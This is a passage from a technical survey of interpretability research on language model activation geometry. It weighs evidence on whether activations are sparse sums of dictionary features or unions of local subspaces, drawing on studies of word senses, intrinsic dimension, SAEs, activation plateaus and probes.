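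If k is 3 or more, any two additions can be linked by a path that avoids the removed vector. The path starts with a small amount of feature A, brings in feature B, and then reduces A to zero. Some addition is always present, so the path never reaches the removed vector, and the punctured neighbourhood is therefore connected. It is also connected around vectors with more active features, so with k = 5 every word's punctured neighbourhood would be a single piece.

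The neighbourhood of a word's vector splits into separate pieces only if some features cannot occur together. Suppose a feature for the word form "bark" can occur with features about trees or features about dogs, but never with both. Removing the word-form vector from its neighbourhood then leaves two pieces, one for each meaning. These correspond to the pieces of the link of "bark" in the simplicial complex of permitted active sets, where the link consists of the feature combinations that can occur with "bark". Temčinas (2018), in *Local Homology of Word Embeddings*, relies on the same relationship between a point's surroundings and its link. He looked for "bank" where the finance and river words intersect, and found that the topology around some word vectors reflects several meanings. A full division into strata was less informative, because very few words fell into the same stratum.

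After rescaling, an accidental crossing along a line would also look much like a glued point, but random directions in 300 dimensions would produce no accidental crossings with k = 5.

### Which data would decide between them

Sums of senses would also make the score correlate with the number of meanings, so the correlation doesn't establish that these words are glued points. Suppose the clothing and sport senses of "tie" are perpendicular and equally common, with related words clustered around each. The vector for "tie" lies midway between them. From that vector, the directions to the two clusters are 135 degrees apart, which adds a merge distance of about 1.85 out of a possible 2. A word with one meaning would lie inside its own cluster and have no such gap.

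The two accounts are easier to tell apart close to the word. If two regions are glued at "tie", clothing words and sport words can both be arbitrarily close to it. If "tie" is a sum of senses, a pure clothing word is about 0.77 away after rescaling, and anything much closer must also be a mixture. A static vocabulary has few words that close, so the score has to use wider neighbourhoods, where the two accounts are hard to distinguish.

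The position of an ambiguous word is easier to test. In the sum account, it depends on how often each sense occurs. If the clothing sense is nine times as common as the sport sense, the word's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the clothing sense and 0.11 with the sport sense. In the gluing account, both senses have the same vector, however rare one of them is.

Arora and colleagues come close to testing this with pseudowords. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout the corpus, and trained a vector for it. With 1,000 pairs, the trained vectors had an average cosine similarity to the predicted weighted sums of 0.91 for GloVe, a standard embedding method, and 0.72 for their own method. The main version of this experiment can't rule out gluing because it held all other words fixed, so the neighbourhoods of the two original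 words could not move together. But when they retrained all the vectors in a further test with word2vec and aligned them with the original ones, the similarity was still between 0.86 and 0.92. This is the best evidence for sums rather than glued points, and repeating the test with pairs of very unequal frequency would strengthen it.

Rawson and colleagues propose the reverse experiment: replacing each sense of a real word with its own invented word and retraining the embeddings. This could help choose between the accounts by showing whether the neighbours of the two senses move apart once the senses no longer share a vector. Counting the groups around the word would not be enough, since both accounts predict a drop.

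### The same word in different contexts

A language model's activations depend on context, so the meanings of "bank" don't have to share a point, and Jakubowski and colleagues expected their effect to be weaker in such models. The same group later applied a similar score to a contextual model in *Local Topology Measures of Contextual Language Model Latent Spaces* (Ruppik, Heck and colleagues, 2024), but without removing the central vector or reducing the neighbours to directions. The score rose strongly with the distance to a vector's neighbours, so it partly measured how thinly the activations were spread. The group didn't test whether the score tracked the number of meanings a word has.

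Sparse sums carry over to contextual models. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) decomposes activations from all layers with one dictionary and finds that the directions most active in early layers usually match one meaning of a word. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of sentences that use a word in different senses. In GPT-2, the word's two activations were very similar, but their SAE features were less similar. For "space", the strongest feature promoted words such as "flight" and "gravity" in one sentence and "layout" and "occupied" in the other. From about the sixth layer on, different senses more often had different strongest features. That measure alone is weak evidence, because an SAE with random features would score highest on it.

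The high similarity between the activations suggests that all senses of a word share a component for the word form. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) reports evidence for this. In nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, neuron activations overlapped more for one word in two senses than for two words with the same sense. Removing 20 dimensions associated with word form closed 37 to 51 per cent of that gap in GPT-2 and Pythia-1B. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the active SAE features did not distinguish a word's senses, and Ait Hou and Hwa interpret these as word-form features. At least one of them is not a word-form feature, because it responds to 232 different ambiguous words and so can't identify any of them.

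If a word has a shared word-form feature and sense features that rarely combine, as in the "bark" example, its activations would form separate pieces without any gluing. Clustering experiments haven't found such clean separation. Mosolova and colleagues clustered activations from BERT, an older language model, on text with a natural mix of ambiguous and unambiguous words. Their best result without a dictionary was 73.6 out of 100, the same as the score for putting all uses of a word into one cluster, and on new words it was slightly below that baseline. Part of the difficulty is deciding how many clusters a word needs, so clearly ambiguous words could still have separate pieces.

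The result may also depend on the layer. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through three models, from GPT-2 to one with 32 billion parameters. The activations for a word's two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, while the next-word predictions kept diverging. Swapping late-layer activations between sentences with different senses also swapped the predictions, so the model still used the difference. A distance-based test could therefore find two pieces in a middle layer and miss them near the output.

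Ambiguous sentences, such as "She walked past the bank", would give a more direct test. If both senses can be partly active, the activations for "bank" should fill the space between the river and finance groups, as the freely combining model predicts. If the senses exclude each other, the activations should lie in one group or the other, or close to the shared word-form vector.

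## Dimension and strata in hidden activations

Hidden activations vary with context, so researchers can collect far more of them than there are embeddings in a vocabulary. Since 2023, researchers have estimated the dimension of these activations layer by layer, sorted them into strata, and fitted flat pieces to separate regions. The results mostly agree with a union of low-dimensional pieces, but they are much weaker evidence that the pieces come from one dictionary, as the sparse-features model requires.

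### One dictionary or unrelated subspaces

A general mixture of subspaces also places activations on flat pieces, but each piece has its own directions, so 256 unrelated pieces of dimension 16 use 4,096 directions. A dictionary with the same number of directions, any 16 of which can be active together, gives about 3 × 10⁴⁴ pieces. Two of these pieces share a line for every feature they have in common.

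The mixture is a special case of the sparse-features model, because a dictionary could hold the directions of all 256 pieces and allow only 256 active sets. A good fit by local subspaces therefore can't contradict the model. Such a fit is evidence for a shared dictionary only if the same directions appear in different pieces, or if directions learned from some combinations also describe new combinations.

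Free combination makes a stronger prediction about clusters. Suppose one strong feature marks the word "Monday" and another marks "March", so the activations for the two words form separate clusters. If weaker context features combine equally with both words, the clusters spread in the same directions and one is roughly a shifted copy of the other. If some context features occur with only one word, the clusters partly differ, but any feature that occurs with both still adds the same vector. In a general mixture, the clusters can spread in unrelated directions.

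Two sheets picked at random from a large dictionary rarely share a feature, so finding no overlap between them is uninformative. Clusters with similar contexts are better candidates for this test. Any measured overlap also needs a baseline, because two unrelated 16-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space typically contain a pair of directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.27, whereas a shared direction gives 1.

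### Dimension from layer to layer

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) tracked estimated dimension across the layers of transformers trained on protein sequences and images. In a protein model with 3 billion parameters, the TwoNN estimate rose to about 32 in the first third of the network, fell to between 5 and 7, and rose again towards the output. In the image models, the estimate peaked early at 25 to 32, and the two larger models had a shallower second peak.

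A similar profile appears in language models. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) examined last-token activations for 20-token sequences in five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. It estimated their intrinsic dimension with GRIDE, which compares the distances to a point's k-th and 2k-th neighbours, with k setting the scale. The estimates were of order 10, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. They usually peaked between layers 6 and 20 of 32, though OPT's peak came later. When the tokens of the source texts were shuffled, the estimates stayed low in all layers. An untrained model had no peak, and in Pythia the peak grew during training. The peak therefore depends on both training and coherent text.

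Newer measurements give similar values. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok recorded about 1,800 activations at each layer of six models. The table compares the models' peak values, excluding the embedding layer.

| Model | Width | TwoNN peak | Maximum-likelihood peak | Maximum-likelihood, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
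| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports dimensions from 5 to 38 for models with widths from 768 to 4,096. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds the mid-layer peak again with 100-word sequences, along with a late peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

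These values count against the simplest version of the sparse-features model. In the earlier example, where 64 equally strong features were drawn evenly from 16,384, the estimate in 768 dimensions was above 100. Real activations give about 20, so their features can't all be equally common, independent and equally strong. This is to be expected, because words and topics recur and a few strong features can determine which activations are neighbours. The estimator measures how distances are spread, so an estimate of 20 doesn't mean that 20 features are active.

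Mabrok interprets the low dimensions and low estimated curvature as signs of a smooth manifold from layer 1 onwards, but neither of the two curvature measures distinguishes a smooth manifold from a union of flat sheets. The first is the share of a neighbourhood's variance that lies outside its main directions. It was of order 10⁻⁵, but it would also be near zero for a flat sheet or for any neighbourhood in which a few directions had enormous variance. The second is how much the best-fitting plane turns between neighbouring points. Mabrok emphasises that this stays bounded, but that is true of any finite sample.

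Schulte and Rügamer doubt that the layer profile tracks dimension. Most network layers are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such a map can't spread a curve into a surface, so the true dimension can fall but not rise from one layer to the next. They show that this also holds for a union of manifolds. Yet when they ran 10,000 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the estimated dimension rose in the early layers. They conclude that the estimates don't follow the true dimension even in relative terms.

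For language models, this argument applies to all positions in the prompt taken together. Most of these studies measure only the last position, which starts with information about just its own token and then receives information from earlier positions. If embeddings could vary continuously, the dimension at that position could rise, up to the dimension of the whole prompt. In the sparse-features model, it could rise because context activates more features, and shuffled text might activate fewer. But that model's equation describes one layer at a time, so it allows a mid-layer peak but doesn't predict one.

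### Clusters of the same word

The estimates also depend on which words the sample contains. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) tested this in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, using sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Each passage ended in a noun, and the number of different nouns in a set ranged from one to 10,000. They applied GRIDE at six scales, from k = 16 to k = 512, where k is now the rank of the farther neighbour.

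Activations for the same noun mostly cluster together. With 100 nouns, each has 100 samples, so an estimate that uses fewer than 100 neighbours can stay inside one cluster, while a larger neighbourhood must include other nouns. The estimate should therefore begin to change when k equals the number of samples per noun, and finish changing at twice that number, when the nearer of the two neighbours must also come from a different noun. The results for Qwen3-8B matched this prediction at every scale. Estimates for seven other models also changed at the predicted point, as did those from the maximum-likelihood estimator.

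The dimension estimate was higher once the neighbourhood extended beyond one word's cluster. Other sheets entering a growing ball can produce this kind of increase, which is much clearer here than in the token embeddings, but separate smooth clusters, one for each word, would produce it too. The sparse-features model easily explains the clusters if each word has its own strong feature, although it doesn't require such features.

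Osman and colleagues also compared nouns with prepositions. In ordinary text, nouns had the higher estimated dimension, but that sample contained more than 2,600 nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension. At the scale used, k = 128, most neighbourhoods lay inside a single word's cluster. If context features combined equally with every word, the clusters would have similar dimensions. The difference therefore suggests that the choice of word affects which context features occur or how strongly they vary. This is consistent with both a shared dictionary with restricted combinations and unrelated subspaces. Osman and colleagues didn't compare the directions in which the clusters spread, which would be needed to distinguish the two.

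The mid-layer peak appeared both inside clusters and across them, so the mixture of words doesn't explain it. A second, sharper peak in the late layers appeared only in the transitional samples, where the farther of the two neighbours had to be a different noun but the nearer one didn't. Osman and colleagues regard this late peak as an artefact. In early and middle layers, nearly all of an activation's closest neighbours were the same noun, but by the final layers that share had fallen to 0.2–0.4 in the most varied samples. The same mixing could contribute to the late peaks in other studies, where common words supply many more samples than rare ones.

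### Two reports of strata

In *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, Li and Sarwate tried to find strata directly. They collected activations from the last hidden layer of several models on 500 texts from each of six sources, including film reviews, tweets and news articles. They trained seven small dictionaries, called experts, on these activations. Each dictionary had 32 directions, and the experts could use 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 or 32 of them at a time. A gating network set how much each expert contributed to reconstructing a given activation.

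Li and Sarwate set the number of strata to five in advance. They measured the dimension of each stratum as the number of principal components needed to explain 75 per cent of its variance. For each stratum, they also calculated the gate-weighted average number of directions its experts used.

| Stratum | RoBERTa: dimension | RoBERTa: directions used | Llama-3.2-1B: dimension | Llama-3.2-1B: directions used | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: dimension | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: directions used |
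|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 20.7 | 2 | 18.4 | 4 | 21.0 |
| 1 | 11 | 20.2 | 16 | 18.6 | 9 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 19.7 | 4 | 11.7 | 3 | 21.3 |
| 3 | 13 | 20.5 | 16 | 19.1 | 12 | 20.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 19.5 | 13 | 17.1 | 8 | 22.9 |

Texts from similar sources tended to fall into the same stratum, and the dimensions of the strata differed widely. Li and Sarwate conclude that the activations form a stratified space. However, almost any division of varied texts into five groups would give groups with different spreads, and Li and Sarwate don't report the same calculation for random groups or for a single smooth cloud. A count of principal components also describes the overall spread of a cluster rather than its dimension near a point. For example, a one-dimensional curve that bends through many directions would need several components.

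The experts' sparsity adds little support, because a gate that weighted all seven experts equally would give an average of exactly 20 directions, and every RoBERTa stratum is within 0.7 of that. The two measures also don't consistently identify the same strata as complex. Strata with more dimensions used more directions in RoBERTa but tended to use fewer in the DeepSeek model.

Li and Sarwate's design can't distinguish a shared dictionary from separate ones. The seven dictionaries contain 224 directions in total, fewer than the number of dimensions in any of the three models, so they could fit without superposition. Because the gate blends the experts' outputs, one reconstruction can draw on up to 140 directions from all seven dictionaries. One dictionary holding all 224 could produce the same reconstructions. The main results compare the strata by dimension and sparsity, not by direction.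 They are consistent with a sparse union, but also with many other kinds of clustered data. A useful control would be one dictionary of 224 directions with the same limit on how many can be active.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, claim that a single concept can spread over several strata. They gave GPT-2, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B text about concepts such as months, planets and chemical elements, added random noise to the activations, and encoded them with pretrained SAEs. They used the SAE's feature strengths across a batch of text to compute a matrix of how strongly each pair of features occurs together. They then estimated the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions in it, ignoring the smallest ones.

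The rank varied by 57 per cent in Pythia-70M, 141 per cent in GPT-2 and 142 per cent in Gemma-2-2B as the noise's standard deviation increased from 0 to 10. Sun and colleagues interpret this as proof that the SAE's representations are stratified.

Matrices of this type form a stratified space, with one stratum for each rank, whatever data they describe. Each point in that space represents a whole batch of text, so a change of rank doesn't mean that individual activations lie on different strata. Noise can also activate SAE features that were inactive on the original text, which could raise the rank even if the activations came from a smooth manifold. The test therefore gives no evidence about whether the network's own activations have singular points. It also can't test for a shared dictionary, because the SAE has one built in.

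In another experiment, Sun and colleagues reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and looked for clusters. GPT-2's activations for months formed 22 clusters before SAE encoding and 18 after it. Across three concepts and three models, the clusters' average dimension ranged from 2.6 to 4.2, and encoding raised it in eight of the nine cases. The activations already formed clusters before encoding, so the SAE didn't create them all. But UMAP can bend flat pieces and split continuous data into separate clusters, so neither the number of clusters nor their dimension is reliable evidence about the original space.

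### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted local pieces on a much larger scale. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, models activations as a collection of elongated Gaussian clouds. An activation in region j is

x = μⱼ + Wⱼz + noise.

Here μⱼ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wⱼ are its main directions of variation, and z gives the position along them. They trained 12 of these models on activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each of the 12 used 100 million activations and had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. They chose ten directions for every region partly to keep training manageable, so ten isn't a measurement of dimension.

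Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered broad themes, such as film genres. Inside the "National" region, one direction promoted words about sport, another promoted words about historic registers, and a third promoted words about committees and legislatures. Nearby regions often had related meanings. An AI judge compared each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours and found that at least one neighbour shared the region's theme for 61 per cent, and all three did for 20 per cent.

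Both the centres and the local directions affect the network's behaviour. Shafran and colleagues tested whether they could find and alter the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. For a city's continent, language or country, using only the centres worked about as well as using both. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, leaving out the local directions reduced accuracy in Gemma from 80 to 39 per cent.

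They also compared the regions with SAEs and found that, weighted by size, 96 per cent of the contributions in their decomposition were interpretable, compared with 29 per cent for the SAEs. This favours regions as a tool for interpretation, but the comparison is uneven. A region gives only two contributions, the centre and the local offset, whereas an SAE gives many separate features. Human annotators judged the local offsets from neighbouring examples, while an AI judge compared existing descriptions of the SAE features with the text. A decomposition can also be easier to interpret without being closer to how the network stores information.

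A sparse union can produce regions like these. A strong feature, or a group that often occurs together, would set the centre, and weaker features would supply the local variation. But if those weaker features combined freely with all the centres, every region would have nearly the same ten directions, and fitting a separate Wⱼ for each region would be unnecessary. Shafran and colleagues didn't compare their model with one in which all regions share a single W, so the quality of their regions doesn't show that the directions differ between regions.

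Their trained models would allow a direct test of the sparse-features model. Under that model, if "National" and "International" have separate regions, both should contain the direction that separates sporting from political uses. The test has to compare whole ten-dimensional subspaces rather than individual columns of Wⱼ, because rotating the columns leaves the fitted cloud unchanged. Regions with related themes should share more directions than unrelated regions, and some of those directions should match almost exactly. If related regions overlapped no more than random subspaces do, unrelated local pieces would be the better description.

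### Local subspaces in GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi, in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared local subspaces with a single global one. They used 150,000 activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, 120,000 for fitting and 30,000 for testing. They divided the fitting set into 256 clusters and found the 16 main directions of each. To reconstruct a test activation, they selected up to 16 of these local subspaces and projected the activation onto their combined span. This explained 84.0 per cent of the test variance, compared with 74.5 per cent for ordinary PCA with 256 directions.

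Both methods use at most 256 dimensions per activation (16 subspaces of 16 dimensions for the local method), but PCA always uses the same 256 directions, while the local method chooses from 4,096. If it chooses the subspaces that fit each activation best, that choice alone can improve the result. In a structureless cloud spread equally across all 768 dimensions, any fixed 256 directions explain one-third of the variance, while the best 16 of 256 random 16-dimensional subspaces for each point would explain nearly half. GPT-2's activations are far from structureless, so these figures don't carry over directly, but a fair comparison needs a similar control with random subspaces.

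The method represents each activation as a sum of components from several subspaces, so the result doesn't show that each activation lies on one of 256 local pieces. With 16 of the 256 subspaces in use, there are about 10²⁵ possible combinations. The method is a block version of the sparse-features model, with one shared dictionary of 4,096 directions. It isn't very sparse, because 256 active directions amount to a third of the space's dimensions. A true mixture would use only the centre and 16 dimensions of the activation's own cluster.

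The 84.0 per cent therefore fits a shared dictionary at least as well as unrelated pieces, but it isn't enough to tell which is right. Dalili and Mahdavi didn't report how much the 256 subspaces overlap in this experiment. Another useful control would be to subtract each cluster's centre and then compare the separate local directions with one set pooled from all clusters. If features combined freely, the pooled set should do about as well as the separate ones.

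In a different experiment, they did measure overlap between the groups of directions that their own version of an SAE had learned. Each group represents one feature with up to six dimensions. For each pair among the 500 most active groups, they found the largest cosine similarity between a direction in one group and a direction in the other. The median was 0.131, about what random five-dimensional subspaces would give, and only about 200 pairs (0.16 per cent) exceeded 0.5. The learned features are therefore mostly distinct from one another, as superposition requires. This doesn't test whether sheets share directions, because a sheet is a sum of several groups, and any two sheets that use the same group share its directions by design.

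*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) comes closest to comparing directions between regions. It divides a model's activations into clusters, gives each one its own PCA basis and dictionary, and defines maps, called transports, from one cluster's basis to another's. If two clusters contain the same feature direction, a suitable transport should carry that direction to itself. But the transports compare PCA bases, and a PCA direction can mix several features. Matching individual dictionary directions would be a more precise test, especially if the directions learned in one cluster could also reconstruct activations in another.

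## Do activations behave like sparse sums

Dimension estimates and local subspaces test the shape of the data, but not whether sparse sums of features produce that shape. Researchers have tested the sums more directly by fitting a dictionary and measuring how few directions each activation needs, or by building artificial sums of features and checking whether a network responds to them as it does to its own activations. The results favour sparse sums over a cloud of points with no structure, but they also suggest that features don't combine freely and that part of each activation may not be sparse.

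### Measuring the number of active features

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, looked for a number that would be close to k if activations really were sparse sums. Counting the non-zero strengths in a fitted decomposition gave values that were too high on synthetic data. They therefore proposed the normalised loss. It starts from a dictionary W and non-negative strengths a, fitted by minimising the squared error plus λ times the sum of the strengths, and equals

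(‖x − Wa‖² + λ Σ aᵢ) / (λ · a_max),

where a_max is the largest strength in an activation, and the top and bottom are each averaged over all activations. If the fit is exact and k features are active at equal strength, the result is k. Weaker features count for less than one, and anything the dictionary fails to explain raises the value.

To calibrate the measure, Deng and colleagues built sparse sums in 256 dimensions from 1,024 random directions, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The normalised loss followed the true value up to about 20 and then levelled off. Since the average strength was half the maximum, a value of 20 corresponds to about 40 active features, so the measure can't distinguish 80 active features from 150. In 64 dimensions, it no longer clearly separated sums of 20 features from non-sparse data. Deng and colleagues warn that sparse sums start to look Gaussian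 when there are far more directions than dimensions, the case that matters most for superposition. They tested at most eight directions per dimension.

They then applied the measure to the token embeddings of small BERT, TinyStories, GPT-Neo and GPT-2 models. The values were far below the value for a standard Gaussian cloud and within the range where the measure had worked on synthetic data. The fitted sums explained over 90 per cent of the variance, and many of the directions were interpretable. For example, the three strongest directions for "season" in GPT-2 corresponded to television and radio shows, the seasons of the year, and lengths of time.

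The tests on hidden activations covered only four small BERT models. The embedding layer was the sparsest, the middle layers were less sparse, and the last layers became sparser again. This resembles the mid-layer peak in estimated dimension. However, λ was the same across a model's layers, and the measure is independent of scale only if λ grows with the activations. Some of the pattern could therefore come from differences in activation size.

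The controls limit what the low values can establish. Deng and colleagues used a Gaussian cloud, a heavy-tailed cloud and vectors of random signs, which all spread equally in every direction, unlike real embeddings. A cloud confined mostly to 20 dimensions needs only about 20 strengths per point even without superposition, and tight clusters need little more than one direction each. A set of clusters and a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the embeddings would have been more demanding controls.

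It is also unclear whether the success of SAEs is evidence for sparse features. In *stefanhex's shortform*, Stefan Heimersheim at first took it as solid evidence that an SAE can compress 512 dimensions into about 100 active features. He then wondered whether SAEs merely do "dataset clustering". A reader who tried to reproduce his clustering results on Pythia explained only 60 per cent of the variance but suspected a calculation error, so it is unclear how much variance clusters alone can explain.

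### Most of the space should be empty

If activations are sparse sums, they cannot occupy most points in activation space. In the earlier example with eight directions in three dimensions, any point off the 28 planes needs at least three features. In a language model, the planes would become subspaces of perhaps 100 dimensions in a space of several thousand. The limit on active features is probably not strict, with 80 active on some tokens and 120 on others, but activations would still be unable to reach nearly all of the space. Interpretability researchers sometimes call such a space spiky.

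Moving in a straight line from one activation to another should therefore leave the data quickly. Suppose two activations each have k features of strength 1, they share no features, and all the feature directions are perpendicular. Halfway between them, 2k features are active at strength 1/2. The nearest point in the union keeps only k of these, so the midpoint's distance from the union is half the length of either activation. Steering should also move activations off the union unless the added vector is made of suitable features.

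Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, moved activations in an early layer and measured how much the final layer changed. When they started from a real activation, the final layer changed little at first, then sharply once they had moved far enough. They called this pattern a plateau. It did not appear when they started from random points drawn from a similar distribution, where the effect rose immediately.

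Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found the same pattern in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They mixed the activations of two prompts in varying proportions. For unrelated prompts, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, then jumped close to the second's and stayed there. For very similar prompts, it changed steadily. Untrained models had no such stable regions, and the boundaries between regions sharpened with training and model size. The regions are much larger than the pieces on which a network of this kind is nearly linear, since hundreds or thousands of internal gates switched on or off along a path that crossed just one boundary.

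Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that the jump in the model's output usually came between 30 and 70 per cent of the way from one activation to another. So an activation can contain a substantial share of another one, which should place it well outside the union of subspaces, and still produce nearly its original output.

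This doesn't contradict sparse sums, because the model's equation describes where activations lie, not how later layers respond to other points. Superposition may require this tolerance, because a network that computes with many overlapping features has to suppress their interference before it builds up. But a network that corrects small departures from a smooth manifold could have the same tolerance.

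### Do plateaus depend on feature directions?

A network that corrects interference should respond more strongly to feature directions than to arbitrary ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by comparing individual directions with mixtures of two. They modelled the network's response as a function of

w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ,

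where v₁ and v₂ are the amounts of movement along the two directions, and w₁ and w₂ are the network's sensitivities to them. If p = 2, mixtures are as effective as the pure directions once the difference in sensitivity has been removed, so neither direction is special. If p is above 2, a mixture has to go further to leave the plateau.

They tried three kinds of candidate feature. The first was the difference between average activations on paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions had a median p of 2.30, compared with 2.19 for frequently active SAE directions and 2.16 for directions chosen to have the largest effect on later layers. Random directions, principal components and differences between unrelated activations all had medians between 1.97 and 2.02. The result for paired prompts held in five other models, and p fell towards 2 as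 the directions were rotated away from the candidate features.

The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture has to go only about 5 per cent further than a pure direction to leave the plateau, compared with 41 per cent if each feature had a completely separate threshold. Imperfect candidate directions may explain part of the difference. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the true ones.

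This is some of the best evidence that later layers respond differently to certain directions, which we can't learn from the shape of the data. It is weaker evidence that activations are sparse sums. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that a mechanism that returns activations to a manifold could produce plateaus without fixed feature directions. In preliminary experiments, they also searched for directions with a high p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

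*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice et al., 2026) gives stronger evidence that activations do not simply follow a Gaussian distribution. It compares real activations from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with samples from a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. Real activations usually grow longer as they pass through a layer, while the Gaussian samples often shrink. At the best layer in each model, ranking by change in length alone placed a real activation above a Gaussian sample between 96.5 and 99.7 per cent of the time.

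Finlayson and colleagues also followed circular paths through pairs of activations. They found a barrier between two real activations, a stretch of the path where a small step at the input causes an unusually large change several layers later. They generally found no barrier between two synthetic activations. The layers therefore separate real activations in a way that a Gaussian model would not capture. But Finlayson and colleagues did not test sums of SAE features, and a set of well-separated clusters could also have barriers.

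Their results also help explain why steering often works in a spiky space. To make Llama switch from English to Chinese, they took its average activation on Chinese text, subtracted its average on English text, and added the difference to its activations. With a single tuned strength, the most likely next token was Chinese for 74.8 per cent of activations on text unlike the tuning text. Choosing the strength separately for each activation, so that it landed in the low-stretch region on the other side of the barrier, raised this to 77.9 per cent. In terms of sparse sums, this vector might remove English features and add Chinese ones. If so, the steered activation could end up close to another permitted sheet, even though the points in between are not permitted.

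### Why probes rarely read zero

A linear probe takes the inner product of an activation with a fixed direction, such as one meant to indicate deception. Since most features are inactive on most tokens, a probe aligned with one feature should usually give only a small score, caused by interference from other features. But probes often give noticeable, graded scores on most tokens.

Some of this is interference. If 100 features with strength 1 are active in random directions, their combined contribution to the reading of an inactive feature has a standard deviation of √(100/d). That is 0.16 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.36 in GPT-2's 768, compared with a reading of about 1 for an active feature. Scores in a small model could therefore look graded even if the feature were either on or off.

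The probe may also respond to several features at once, or its feature may be active throughout the texts researchers chose to test. A trained probe also may not point along a feature. In another note, stefanhex explains that logistic regression, a standard way to train probes, finds the direction that best separates two groups of activations. If another source of variation overlaps with the feature, the best separating direction tilts away from the feature to cancel that variation. In this example, the difference between the two groups' averages would recover the feature, provided the other variation is uncorrelated with the feature.

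*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that linear probes can fail badly even when the sparse-features model is true. In synthetic data with 10,000 features, probes recovered the features with a score below 0.1, where 1 is perfect. An algorithm that was given the true dictionary and solved for sparse feature strengths scored at least 0.83 at every size tested, including on new combinations of features. A feature can therefore be present as a direction and still be hard to read with a single inner product. Graded scores count against the sparse-features model only if they remain after sparse decoding with a dictionary known to be good.

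### Artificial sums of SAE features

If any small set of features can occur together, random sums of SAE features should behave like real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in an early layer of GPT-2. For each real activation, they found the active SAE features and their strengths, then replaced the features with others in three ways. In the first, they chose the replacements at random. In the second, they chose features that fire about as often as the originals. In the third, they also tried to match the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

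They moved real activations towards each kind of artificial activation and recorded where the output changed fastest. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the distribution of these positions and the distribution for movement towards another real activation. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Movement towards | Steps of fixed length | Steps scaled to the distance |
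|---|---|---|
| Gaussian sample | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random SAE features | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Features with similar firing rates | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Similar firing rates and angles | 0.11 | 0.22 |

When Giglemiani and colleagues used steps of fixed length, matching the angles made artificial activations behave much more like real ones. But different kinds of artificial activations lie at different distances from the starting point. When they scaled the steps to that distance, the random sums behaved slightly more like real activations than the matched sums did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SAE directions matter to the network, but poor evidence that their arrangement does.

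The plateau results are clearer. Giglemiani and colleagues moved each kind of activation towards a random point and found that real activations could move furthest before the output changed by a set amount. Sums with matched firing rates had the weakest plateaus, while sums with matched angles had plateaus about as strong as those of Gaussian samples. SAE reconstruction error explained little of the gap, which suggests that rewriting a real activation as a sparse sum preserves most of its plateau and that replacing the features weakens it.

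The result is therefore evidence against the idea that features can combine freely, but activations could still be sparse sums of features. A random set of SAE features might include one for French legal text, one for Python indentation and one for the end of a recipe. Their sum is as sparse as a real activation, but no text would produce it, so later layers were not trained to handle it. Giglemiani and colleagues did not control for which features occur together, and doing so would be the obvious next step. Their test also covers only one layer of one small model.

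For the geometry, restricted combinations mean fewer sheets at each face, but the crossings disappear only if the restrictions are severe.

### What SAEs leave unexplained

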